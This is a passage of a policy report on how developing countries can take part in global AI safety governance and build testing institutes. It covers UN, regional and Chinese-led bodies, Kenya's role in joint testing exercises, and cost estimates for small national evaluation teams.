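The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in time for May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Before then, the panel plans to publish short briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance measures work. It also plans consultations, where a university in Kampala, for example, could submit its results. But the panel reviews research and doesn't test models, so it can't review the safety of medical chatbots in Chichewa unless someone else has tested them.

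### What governments did in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance let governments talk for two days but gave them no power to make decisions. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number of countries at more than 170. So about 20 to 30 of the UN's 193 members seem not to have attended, although all could.

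The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue. El Salvador has about six million people, so a country doesn't need to be large or rich to get such a role. The plenaries covered AI's opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

The co-chairs wrote a summary of what they had heard, but governments did not negotiate a declaration. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN Innovation Network, reproduces the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence". Participants broadly agreed that AI can help development if countries build the capacity to use and govern it, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment. They also agreed that human rights, especially children's, must be protected and that no government or company can govern AI alone. Almost any government could accept these points, partly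 because they don't require AI developers to do anything.

More specific ideas, including Costa Rica's on incident reporting, remained proposals. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance wanted governments to invest in public computing power and apply the climate treaty's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a pledge on child safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries.

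The United States sent working-level officials. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the US couldn't stop the panel from starting work, but it can ignore the panel's findings.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the 2024 agreement that led to it. The General Assembly has not authorised a third. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a Brookings discussion saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found it too abstract. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking.

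Money is a bigger problem than attendance. The panel and the Dialogue have no large budget of their own and rely on staff from existing UN offices, and the UN is short of cash. In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI, and in July he promised further proposals on building their capacity (United Nations, 2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

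The UN also has a smaller group with easier access to company executives. The AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026, has about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so safety may get little time. But national leaders could use it to question executives in person about safety, such as why a developer doesn't test its models in Hausa.

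### Southeast Asia's network

ASEAN created its AI Safety Network in 2025, when Malaysia held the association's rotating chair. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, explained the plan at a session in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He wanted a permanent institution so that work on AI risks would outlast the governments that began it. He also wanted regulators who could enforce standards and experts who could anticipate the risks of next-generation technology. He mentioned online fraud, scams and deepfakes among the dangers already present.

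Permanence matters particularly in ASEAN because a different country takes the chair each year. The Philippines took over from Malaysia in 2026, and later chairs may care less about AI safety than Malaysia did. So far the network has a founding text and aims, but no known budget, permanent staff or test results.

ASEAN governments normally decide by consensus, and the association has little power over a member that ignores a decision. Its advantage is its market of nearly 700 million people, which is probably large enough to make a shared safety test worthwhile for developers. But the network's published aims don't commit members to accept one another's tests.

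### The African Union and the Africa AI Council

The African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030 and covers AI's benefits and risks, skills, investment and cooperation. It gives diplomats from the Union's 55 members a common position to argue from. But it doesn't bind those members, who have to pass and pay for their own laws. The Union also depends on foreign partners for much of its programme budget, and those partners may have their own preferences about which parts of the strategy to support.

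Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments, announced the Africa AI Council in Kigali in April 2025. The council is separate from the African Union and is meant to coordinate work on computing power, data, skills and governance. African leaders at the same meeting proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but that figure was a target, and the council has no known budget on that scale.

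Neither the Union nor the council is known for testing AI models. Both could help agree on what Africa needs, and the council could bring neighbouring countries' scientists together, as Wiaterek and Perlo suggest. An African government that wants test results soon will have to produce them itself or work with Kenya, the only African member of the international network.

### Who gets into the international network

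The international network's ten members choose what to test together. They don't seem to have published clear criteria for admitting others. Having an AI safety institute doesn't seem to determine membership, since Kenya is a member and India is not. Existing members probably invite governments they want to work with, though India may have preferred to stay out.

Membership gave Kenya a small influence on the tests. Teams from much richer countries tested AI agents on the fraud tasks that Kenya's team had written. Members appear to pay mostly for their own staff and computing, so a poor country mainly has to give up the time of a few specialists it may need elsewhere.

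The network can't require developers to do anything. Its members' governments can if their laws allow it, but the US, which has the most leverage over American companies, took part in neither language exercise. A result from Kenya can therefore reach British and Japanese testers fairly easily without changing what developers in California do.

### BRICS and China's new organisation

BRICS is a group of 11 emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025 its leaders issued a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role. At their summit in Delhi in September 2026 they agreed on more practical projects, including a training platform called BRICS Connect, a network of business incubators, an innovation fund and a store of research. Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, gives these details in the article *Интеллектуальное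 большинство* and notes that BRICS still has no permanent body for AI.

China hopes its World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will fill that gap. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and by 12 August 2026 the number of signatories had grown from 29 to 38. China was the first to ratify, in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

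Any state may join WAICO. Each member has one vote on its council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. The organisation covers only civilian AI and aims to coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects.

At least 13 of WAICO's 38 signatories are African, slightly more than the number of African countries that signed the New Delhi declaration. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, and Fudan University (2026) reports that Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed on 31 July. Participants in the Brookings discussion therefore seem to have been wrong that WAICO had few African members. If all 38 ratify, a two-thirds majority will take 26 votes, so 13 African members voting together could block a decision.

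Members can block a proposal more easily than they can write one, though. Sytnik argues that equal votes don't give them an equal part in preparing decisions. The secretariat will be in Shanghai, and the agreement doesn't require the chair to rotate among regions in a fixed order. WAICO intends to help set technical standards, but the agreement creates no permanent independent scientific body. This is a serious gap for safety, because members would have no scientists of their own to check a standard that China had drafted.

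WAICO's funding raises similar doubts. Members pay annual fees, and the organisation can also take donations from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. The agreement doesn't limit one donor's share or require a public register of donations. One rich member could therefore pay for most of the programmes and have a lot of influence over them, regardless of the votes.

China has also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised 30 countries a weather-warning system called MAZU, and it plans to work with regional organisations to set up centres for applying AI. These offers may matter more to a poor government than a vote on the council, but they mainly provide access to AI rather than the ability to test it. Some participants at Brookings thought that China had so far helped other countries more through open-weight models than through diplomacy.

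China is also interested in testing. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations everywhere to pool their evaluation methods and resources. This could give countries outside the international network another way to take part in testing, though the invitation does not yet offer any shared tests.

WAICO members have started to make their own proposals. At a first summit in Beijing, Iran's delegates asked for a department on AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They also complained about sanctions and the military use of AI by the US and Israel. Such disputes could take members' time away from testing.

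BRICS members disagree about WAICO. Seven of the 11 signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not, and the Delhi declaration doesn't mention WAICO. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gives members real influence. But India wants to speak for developing countries itself, which gives it a reason not to join.

### American alternatives and the US–China channel

The US State Department coordinates a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Argentina, El Salvador and Kazakhstan, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The US and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Pax Silica is about supply chains, so it offers a country little say over safety tests. Many members seem to want a promise of continued access to American models after the Fable 5 shutdown.

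Kazakhstan belongs to both the American Pax Silica and the Chinese WAICO. Neither agreement forbids this, but Sytnik reports that US officials have drafted a warning that countries that join WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica. If the US acts on the warning, a country that joined both for flexibility would have to choose between them. China, by contrast, has invited the US to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

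On 25 September 2026 the US announced regular talks with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so these talks could affect the risks from AI models more than any of the larger meetings. No developing country besides China takes part. If an American or Chinese model caused an incident that threatened Brazil's banks, Brazil would have to rely on one of the two governments to warn it.

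### Legitimacy or evidence

The table compares the main groups.

| Group | Who sets the agenda | Who may join | What it can decide | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Its 40 members | Experts appointed by the General Assembly | What its reports say | Mostly existing UN offices |
| UN Dialogue | Two co-chairs, after consultations | All 193 UN members, with companies and civil society | Nothing binding | Mostly existing UN offices |
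| ASEAN AI Safety Network | ASEAN governments | ASEAN members | Nothing binding on companies | No known budget |
| African Union | Its member governments | African states | Guidance for national policy | Members and foreign partners |
| Africa AI Council | Smart Africa | People Smart Africa appoints | Recommendations | No known budget |
| International network | Its ten members | Governments the members accept | Joint tests and guidance | Mostly each member for itself |
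| BRICS | The country in the chair, with the others' consent | Countries the members invite | Joint statements and projects | Members |
| WAICO | Its council, with a secretariat in Shanghai | Any state | Its own programmes | Fees, donations and project income |

People who favour universal bodies argue that everyone should have a say in governing AI because it affects everyone. A minister in Malawi, for example, may not trust a standard that ten governments wrote without her, but she might trust the same standard if African scientists had worked on it and her own government had been able to object. Pakistan has already complained in Geneva about standards set by a few states and firms.

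The UN can produce expert work quickly once governments have settled who will do it, despite the usual objection that a group of 193 countries moves too slowly for a technology that changes every few months. The panel's first report came about 21 months after the 2024 agreement, but the scientists needed less than five of those months. Governments spent the rest negotiating and choosing members. Getting governments to act on the expert work is harder than producing it.

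Small groups have an advantage when the work requires close cooperation, as the network's joint testing exercises did. A meeting of 163 delegations can't debate how to score a single answer. But the network has only ten members, and none is from Latin America or South Asia, so a fraud common in Peru could easily go untested.

The network could admit a few more countries without becoming unwieldy. India, Brazil and Indonesia would be obvious candidates because they have many users and some technical staff. Each new member would add work, since every task needs another translation and people to score the answers, but each would also bring knowledge that the others lack. Smaller countries such as Malawi would still have no say, so the network would also need a way to take requests from non-members.

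Some people think middle powers could have much more influence if they worked together, but no group in the table can act for all the countries outside the AI leaders. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026) says the New Delhi session was about how developing economies could avoid remaining "rule-takers". At that session Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the rest of the world has more people and economic power than the leading AI countries. This is true of the combined total, but those countries have no shared body that can use that power. For example, developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly and could pass a resolution asking for tests in more languages, but OpenAI could legally ignore the resolution.

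### Matching the route to the aim

The UN and regional bodies are the best places to start for a government that wants to set the agenda. El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue although it has no large AI industry, and Malaysia used its one-year term as ASEAN chair to put AI safety on a regional programme. Setting the agenda in these bodies mainly takes good diplomats and a clear proposal.

A country that wants to produce evidence gets more from the international network, because other testers can repeat its work and find its mistakes. A country outside the network can still publish its own tests and send them to the UN panel.

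None of these groups can order a developer to change a model. ASEAN probably comes closest among the regional bodies because its members could set conditions for access to a large market, but they would first have to agree on them. WAICO members could ask China, which has power over its own developers, to have Chinese models tested in their languages before it offers those models as aid. China might well agree to a test that made its models more popular, but probably not to one that delayed a release.

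Kenya is well placed to combine several routes. It belongs to the international network and signed the New Delhi declaration, and France involved it in the G7 summit of rich democracies in June 2026. It also shares Swahili with Tanzania and Uganda. If Kenyan testers found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili, Tanzanian and Ugandan health workers could check whether it made the same mistakes in their clinics, and other network members could repeat the test to rule out a scoring error.

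Kenya could then send the results to the UN panel and, in New York, ask the developer in front of other governments when it would fix the problem. If the company still did nothing, Kenya would again have to rely on threatening to restrict access to its market. But Tanzania and Uganda would have seen the same evidence and might join in.

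## The institutions, staff and money that leadership needs

To challenge a developer in New York over dangerous medical advice in Swahili, Kenya would first need people in Nairobi to collect the evidence. If a nurse notices that a chatbot has recommended an adult's dose for a baby, she needs somewhere to report it, and an official there has to notice that three other clinics have reported the same thing. Swahili speakers write test questions, an engineer puts them to the model, and the speakers score the answers. If the health ministry bought the chatbot, somebody also needs the legal power to see the ministry's contract and records. A diplomat takes the results to the developer and to other governments. The team has to repeat most of this work when the developer releases a new version.

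| Working part | What it is for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Inspecting systems and getting answers from whoever runs them | A ministry or supplier can refuse, as Telangana's government did |
| Technical staff | Running tests and finding faults in the tests themselves | The country depends on other people's results |
| Model access and computing power | Putting questions to a model, and repeating the test later | Testers can only comment on somebody else's records |
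| Local-language testers | Writing realistic questions and scoring the answers | Dangerous answers pass because nobody understands them |
| Incident reporting | Finding failures that no test anticipated | Each clinic or family thinks its case is a one-off |
| Diplomats who stay in post | Taking evidence to developers and other governments | Each new envoy has to rebuild the contacts |
| Funding over several years | Keeping the team together and testing new versions | The team breaks up when the project ends |

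Besides translating, local-language testers can think of phrases to try that an AI system might misunderstand. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) summarises an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency.

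Incident reporting also depends on people close to the system. Indian officials have proposed an incident database that would cover security breaches as well as safety failures, according to New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). But a clerk who finds that software has confused two men with similar names may mistake this for a typing error and never report it.

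The simplest kind of model access is an ordinary account, which lets testers send questions and read the answers. That is enough to find out whether a chatbot gives bad advice in Swahili, but finding out why may require access to the model's inner workings. Testers can warn the public in time only if they get access before the model is released.

### Who designs a test and who controls what it runs on

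A country can have several of these parts and still control very little. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access that the evaluation needs.

They also distinguish two levels of design authority. A tester has some control over the content when writing a task, such as one about mobile-money fraud. Control over part of the framework comes from setting rules that affect every task, such as whether an answer passes if it gives a warning and then harmful instructions.

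Adan and colleagues then ask on what terms evaluators get their resources, whether the test is good enough for its purpose, and how independent the evaluators are. Evaluators are fully independent if they can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue their work without anyone's approval. Combining the two kinds of authority gives four arrangements.

| Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | Name of the arrangement | Example |
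|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | Extractive collaboration | A Spanish study of African ultrasound scans |
| The local team | Outsiders, or nobody | Dependent innovation | Uhura, a test in six African languages |
| The local team | The local team, at least partly | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study in Uganda |
| Outsiders | The team running the tests | Execution without design | The EU AI Office in the joint testing exercises |

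To see how common these arrangements are in Africa, Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations between November 2022 and December 2025. They examined 47 of more than 200 candidates and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

In the Spanish study, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients. Ten African co-authors got credit for collecting images, but researchers in Spain developed the model and did all the analysis. The whole study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why the African hospitals had no part in the analysis.

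The African research community Masakhane had much more control over Uhura. Masakhane translated two English tests by hand and used them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI supplied free credits for its models, and several co-authors worked for the company. Masakhane could publish its results but couldn't be sure of repeating the tests on the next model.

Teams that had authority only over design got at most a "partial" rating for independence, and only two projects got a "high" rating. Sunbird AI paid for about 20 hours on powerful chips with a foundation grant. South African researchers used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers to build SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, which they used to test whether models recognise emotion.

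These ratings are less informative than they look. Adan and colleagues define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team without infrastructure could hardly get a high rating, as they acknowledge. They also count a foundation's grant as the team's own resource for as long as it lasts, but a cloud company's credits as only partly the team's own. That makes sense if the company can withdraw the credits halfway through, but Sunbird AI still needs another grant to continue. Neither highly rated team was testing a frontier developer's closed model, the kind that is hardest to get access to.

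The cases show that a local team can do useful work cheaply, but all 12 projects relied on resources that would run out. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, needed five short-term sources of support.

### Kenya and Canada in the joint exercises

The international network has published three joint testing exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a Meta model, but they didn't report what the other members did. The February and July 2025 exercises covered several languages, hacking skills and AI agents.

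Kenya's role grew between the two later exercises. In February, its team scored answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis of them. In July, it also wrote ten new tasks, with simulated tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Of the other institutes not leading that exercise, only France's contributed new tasks. But Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and provided the scoring guides. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

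The table gives their count for all ten members. The last column includes exercises that an institute led or for which it designed new tasks, measures or variations.

| Institute | Led | Ran models | Designed something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
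| EU | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Canada is much richer than Kenya, but it has no record of running models either. Its team translated and scored answers in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analyses, much as Kenya's did for Swahili, and it is recorded as designing less than Kenya. So a country's income doesn't determine its role, and the way the network divides the work must explain part of it.

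Canada could probably have run the models, though, and may have chosen to leave that to others, while Kenya may have had no choice. We can't tell from the published reports, and "none recorded" doesn't mean that a team did nothing, because the lead institutes may have described their own work in more detail. The models may also have been run in one place because results are easier to compare when one laboratory uses the same settings. Interviews with the Kenyan and Canadian teams would answer the question better, and Adan and colleagues plan to do some.

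Smaller members would probably have more control if each member led the testing for at least one type of harm, including the scoring, and had direct access to the models. It would also help if each could publish separately and keep using the tasks and tools it had helped to build. Kenya has no documented right to rerun the July tests, even the ten tasks it wrote, though the network could grant that right at almost no cost.

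### Three institutes compared

Accounts of Kenya's AI safety institute differ. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues write that Kenya's has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly recorded computing power of its own, and they give no figure for its staff or budget. Both accounts could be right if a team has formed within the government without becoming a separate body. Kenya joined the network through its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

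In December 2024, India's government told the upper house of parliament that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about the scope and operating model of its planned AI safety institute (Rajya Sabha, 2024). *India Takes the Lead* (IndiaAI, 2025) describes the resulting "hub and spoke" design, in which universities and companies take on projects for a small centre. The government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) reports that tools and frameworks are in development.

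| | Kenya | India | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | No founding law known | Part of a government programme, no founding law known | Directorate inside a ministry |
| Budget | Not known | Not known, but its programme area has 205 million rupees over five years | £100 million at its start in 2023 |
| Staff | Permanent team of unknown size | Not known | More than 100 technical staff |
| Model access | None of its own on record | Not known | Voluntary agreements with developers, including before release |
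| Published work | Swahili analyses and fraud tasks in joint reports | Tools and frameworks in development | Regular tests of frontier models, guidance and research |

Author lists give a rough idea of the difference in size. Adan and colleagues estimate that the July report has four authors from Kenya, 11 from Britain and 12 from Singapore.

India's national AI programme has set aside 205 million rupees (about $2.3 million at 90 rupees to the dollar) for "Safe & Trusted AI", according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). That is 0.2% of the programme's five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees. Computing power gets 44%. The safety money also has to cover checklists for companies and governance guidelines, so India's AI safety institute may get only part of it. But the government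 set this budget ten months before it announced the institute, and may have found more money since.

Promised money can also arrive late. India budgeted 20 billion rupees for the AI programme in the year to March 2026, then cut this to 8 billion, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The ministry had spent only 32% of the revised amount when a parliamentary committee looked into it, as *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays in MeitY's AI and semiconductor push* reports. The committee blamed unrealistic budgets and slow releases of money for problems across the ministry's AI and chip programmes, according to ThePrint. A team of eight may lose its engineers during cuts or delays that a large programme could survive.

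None of the three institutes seems to have a legal right to test a developer's model. Developers cooperate with Britain's partly because it has skilled staff and a government that matters to them. Kenya wouldn't get the same access just by copying the British institute's structure. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) questioned whether India needed to follow the British, American or Singaporean model. It noted that Indian sceptics saw safety institutes as rule-making bodies, and so as another extension of the regulatory state. That may be one reason India chose a loose network of research projects over an inspectorate.

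Kenya might take the opposite approach. It has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, according to the International Science Council (2026). A Senate bill would create an AI commissioner who would work independently, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The commissioner could demand testimony and inspect AI systems in government and business, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya moves to create AI watchdog*. The families in Telangana needed someone with these powers. The commissioner could use them much more easily on a lender or ministry in Nairobi than on a laboratory in California.

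### What a small testing team would cost

Suppose a middle-income country wants to test chatbots in five of its languages. It writes 1,000 questions in each language, and two people each spend three minutes scoring every answer. Scoring one model takes 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours. Scoring ten models a year takes 5,000 hours, which is about three full-time jobs at 1,700 working hours a year.

The country can't hire just three people, because few people know all five languages well. It needs at least ten, two for each language, each working about 500 hours a year. Students are easy to recruit for such part-time jobs. Nurses would be much better at spotting a wrong dose, but it is hard to keep them in these jobs.

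The scorers are also the cheapest part of the team. The salaries below are illustrative assumptions that a ministry would need to replace with local figures.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers | Equivalent of 3 full-time jobs at $12,000 | $36,000 |
| Engineers | 3 at $45,000 | $135,000 |
| Specialists in language and medicine | 2 at $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Director and liaison officer | 2 at $40,000 | $80,000 |
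| Model access and computing | Ten models, with repeat runs | $30,000 |
| Office, travel, legal advice and security | 20% of the above | $68,000 |
| Total | | $409,000 |

This is close to a fifth of India's five-year budget for safe and trusted AI, so the entire budget would pay for roughly one team of this size for five years.

The computing power needed to test an AI model costs little. Running an open-weight model on eight chips for 100 hours takes 800 chip-hours. ISPP's *India's AI Push* (2026) gives a subsidised Indian price of 65 rupees per chip-hour, which brings the total to 52,000 rupees, or less than $600. At $3 per chip-hour, it would be $2,400. Testing a finished model is far cheaper than training one, so a government can start before it has a national supercomputer. But even a small bill is a problem for a researcher without a budget, and Adan and colleagues cite an estimate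 that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need.

The total is sensitive to two assumptions. If foreign employers raised engineers' salaries to $120,000, the team would cost about $680,000. If the team tested agents, whose records are longer, scoring might take 15 minutes per task instead of three. Scoring 1,000 tasks in five languages would then take 2,500 hours per model, and ten models would need about 15 full-time scorers. A small institute would do better to test only two or three agents, but thoroughly.

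The example leaves out tests for biological weapons and most advanced hacking, which need specialists, secure buildings and far more computing power. A country with $409,000 should leave those tests to the British and American institutes.

### National, regional or independent

Orembo doubts that most of Africa's 54 countries can build such institutions. She proposes one regional institute, working through the African Union, that would pool scarce experts and use the Union's existing strategies on data and AI. Segun and colleagues propose something similar as part of a five-point plan:

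- AI policy would begin with the human rights of the people most exposed to harm, and those people would have a say in it.
- An African AI Safety Institute would test models made on the continent, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to test frontier models.
- Schools, universities and charities would teach people how AI works and how to recognise generated falsehoods.
- An early warning system would look for deepfakes and organised disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, using benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.
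- An annual African Union forum would report on AI safety, draft model regulations and negotiate jointly with technology companies. It would have a mandate of at least ten years.

The plan's main weakness is that it has no budget and doesn't say what should come first. If the early warning system scans private messages for inflammatory stories in Oromo, it could help prevent violence, but it could also help a government find its critics. It would need strict limits on what it reads and who sees the results. Segun and colleagues worry about this kind of surveillance elsewhere in the paper. The forum's joint negotiations are more promising because they could let countries demand together a test that a small country can't demand alone.

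Pooling saves a lot of money. If ten countries each ran the team in the example, they would spend about $4.1 million a year in total. A shared laboratory with ten times as many scorers as one team, but only twice as much of everything else, would cost about $1.2 million, or less than $120,000 per country, and still cover five languages for each country.

A regional institute couldn't demand records from a welfare office in Lilongwe unless Malawi's law allowed it. Its members would also argue about where to base it and whose languages to test first. And it might hesitate to publish evidence that a member government's software was cutting families off from food. The best arrangement is probably for countries to share engineers, computing and relations with developers, while each keeps its own legal powers and incident reporting.

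Independent research networks can start sooner than either. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began at the New Delhi summit, has founding partners from India, Africa and Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, director of Digital Futures Lab, a founding partner, said at the launch that many poorer countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil-society groups could find risks that laboratories miss. The network's first projects include benchmarks in several languages, a classification of harms to women for use in incident reports, and a study of whether language models help doctors.

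Another of its projects concerns public procurement, which may be the most useful for a government with little power. A health ministry about to sign a contract can require the supplier to allow tests, report failures and fix them by a set date. Because the supplier wants the contract, the ministry can set these terms without a new law or allies.

A research network can't compel anyone to respond to it, though, and it depends on project funding. This one isn't entirely separate from government, since Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI programme, said his team had helped develop the idea. According to Digital Watch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founding partners, said at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate. A university with only two qualified people can't spare both of them for the networks' meetings.

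### Political pressure, lost staff and outside money

An institute that tests government software will eventually find faults that embarrass a minister, so it needs protection from political pressure. Under Kenya's bill, the president would nominate the AI commissioner, parliament would confirm the nominee, and the commissioner would appoint the rest of the staff. A timid or partisan commissioner could therefore weaken the whole office. A board with members from the courts, universities and patients' groups would reduce that risk, as would a fixed term and a duty to publish every test result after, say, 90 days.

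Governments also tend to put the same people in charge of promoting AI and restraining it. Kenya's cabinet set up a committee on AI in June 2026, and CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* lists the committee's tasks as including innovation, jobs and economic growth as well as safeguards. India's institute is part of a programme whose main purpose is to build an AI industry, and companies can join its projects. This helps testers get attention and technical advice, but if their budget depends on the programme's success, they have a reason to judge its products leniently.

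Kenya's diplomacy shows the value of keeping one person in post and the risk of depending on that person. President William Ruto appointed Thigo in March 2024, and Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, calls what followed a "masterclass" in positioning. Thigo represented Kenya when it joined the network in 2024 and spoke at the research network's launch in 2026. But his office also does much other work, and the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) covers satellite data, a meeting with Uber and a food trade fair. Kenya's next general election is due in August 2027, and a new president could choose a new envoy. The office's training of trade, immigration and education attachés in AI is a sensible precaution because it means that more than one person understands the subject.

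Pay is the main difficulty in keeping engineers. The engineers in the example earn $45,000, and a developer or foreign bank could offer them several times that. The institute could offer joint posts with universities, interesting problems and the right to publish, but some people will still leave, so it should keep good records and make sure that at least two people can run each test. Jomo Kenyatta University says it has joined a UN-supported AI training network that started in July 2026. The network may help to replace engineers who leave.

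People who leave can still contribute. Segun and colleagues note that Africans abroad, charities and universities already do much of the work on African AI safety. A former employee who now works at an AI developer might be the person there who answers the institute's emails.

Outside money is harder to avoid. Most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council. AI developers that run access programmes for researchers require a new application for each project, and they don't publish their rules on what researchers may say about the results. Adan and colleagues report no case in which a company cut off an African team because of its findings, but a team that will need more credits from OpenAI has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI's model.

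A government can reduce this pressure by paying core salaries itself and using donor money for extras such as adding new languages. It can also buy ordinary model access, which costs little, so that basic tests don't depend on a company's goodwill.

Foreign help can shape an institute in other ways. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues, young campaigners mostly from developing countries, asked rich countries to study the obstacles to safety institutes in poorer ones and to help set up such institutes within two years. They also wanted fellowships and partnerships between institutes. Fellowships would help, but if the donors also chose which harms to test for and how to score the results, the new institute would be in Kenya's position in the joint exercises, where others had most of the authority over the design.

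### Where to start

A middle-income country such as Kenya or Indonesia could build up its institute in roughly this order:

1. In the first six months, put testing and incident reporting into every government contract for AI, and name one office that receives the reports.
2. By the end of the first year, test one important system in two languages with ordinary user access, and publish the results even if they are dull.
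3. In the second year, hire the engineers on five-year funding and have them repeat a published foreign test, to find out whether they get the same answer.
4. Pass a law that gives the institute access to systems used by government, banks and hospitals, with a fixed term for its head.
5. In the third year, join or propose a joint exercise on condition of leading one type of harm, including the scoring, and keeping the tools afterwards.
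6. Take the results to developers and ask for access before release, preferably together with neighbours who need the same test.

The contracts come first because they cost almost nothing and give the testers something to inspect. The request for early access comes last because a developer has little reason to grant it to a team that has never published a test. If the government ignores the first year's findings, it should fix that problem before spending money on engineers.

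A poor country could begin with one official and a part-time university engineer, testing models in a single language. Scoring 1,000 answers twice takes 100 hours per model, so testing three models a year would take 300 hours of scoring. This would cost about $40,000 a year: $15,000 for the official, $15,000 for the engineer, $3,000 for scorers and model access, and 20% on top for overheads. The official would collect incident reports from clinics and welfare offices, and read foreign test results before ministries bought AI systems. The country could later buy its share of a regional laboratory, and contribute its tested questions and incident records.
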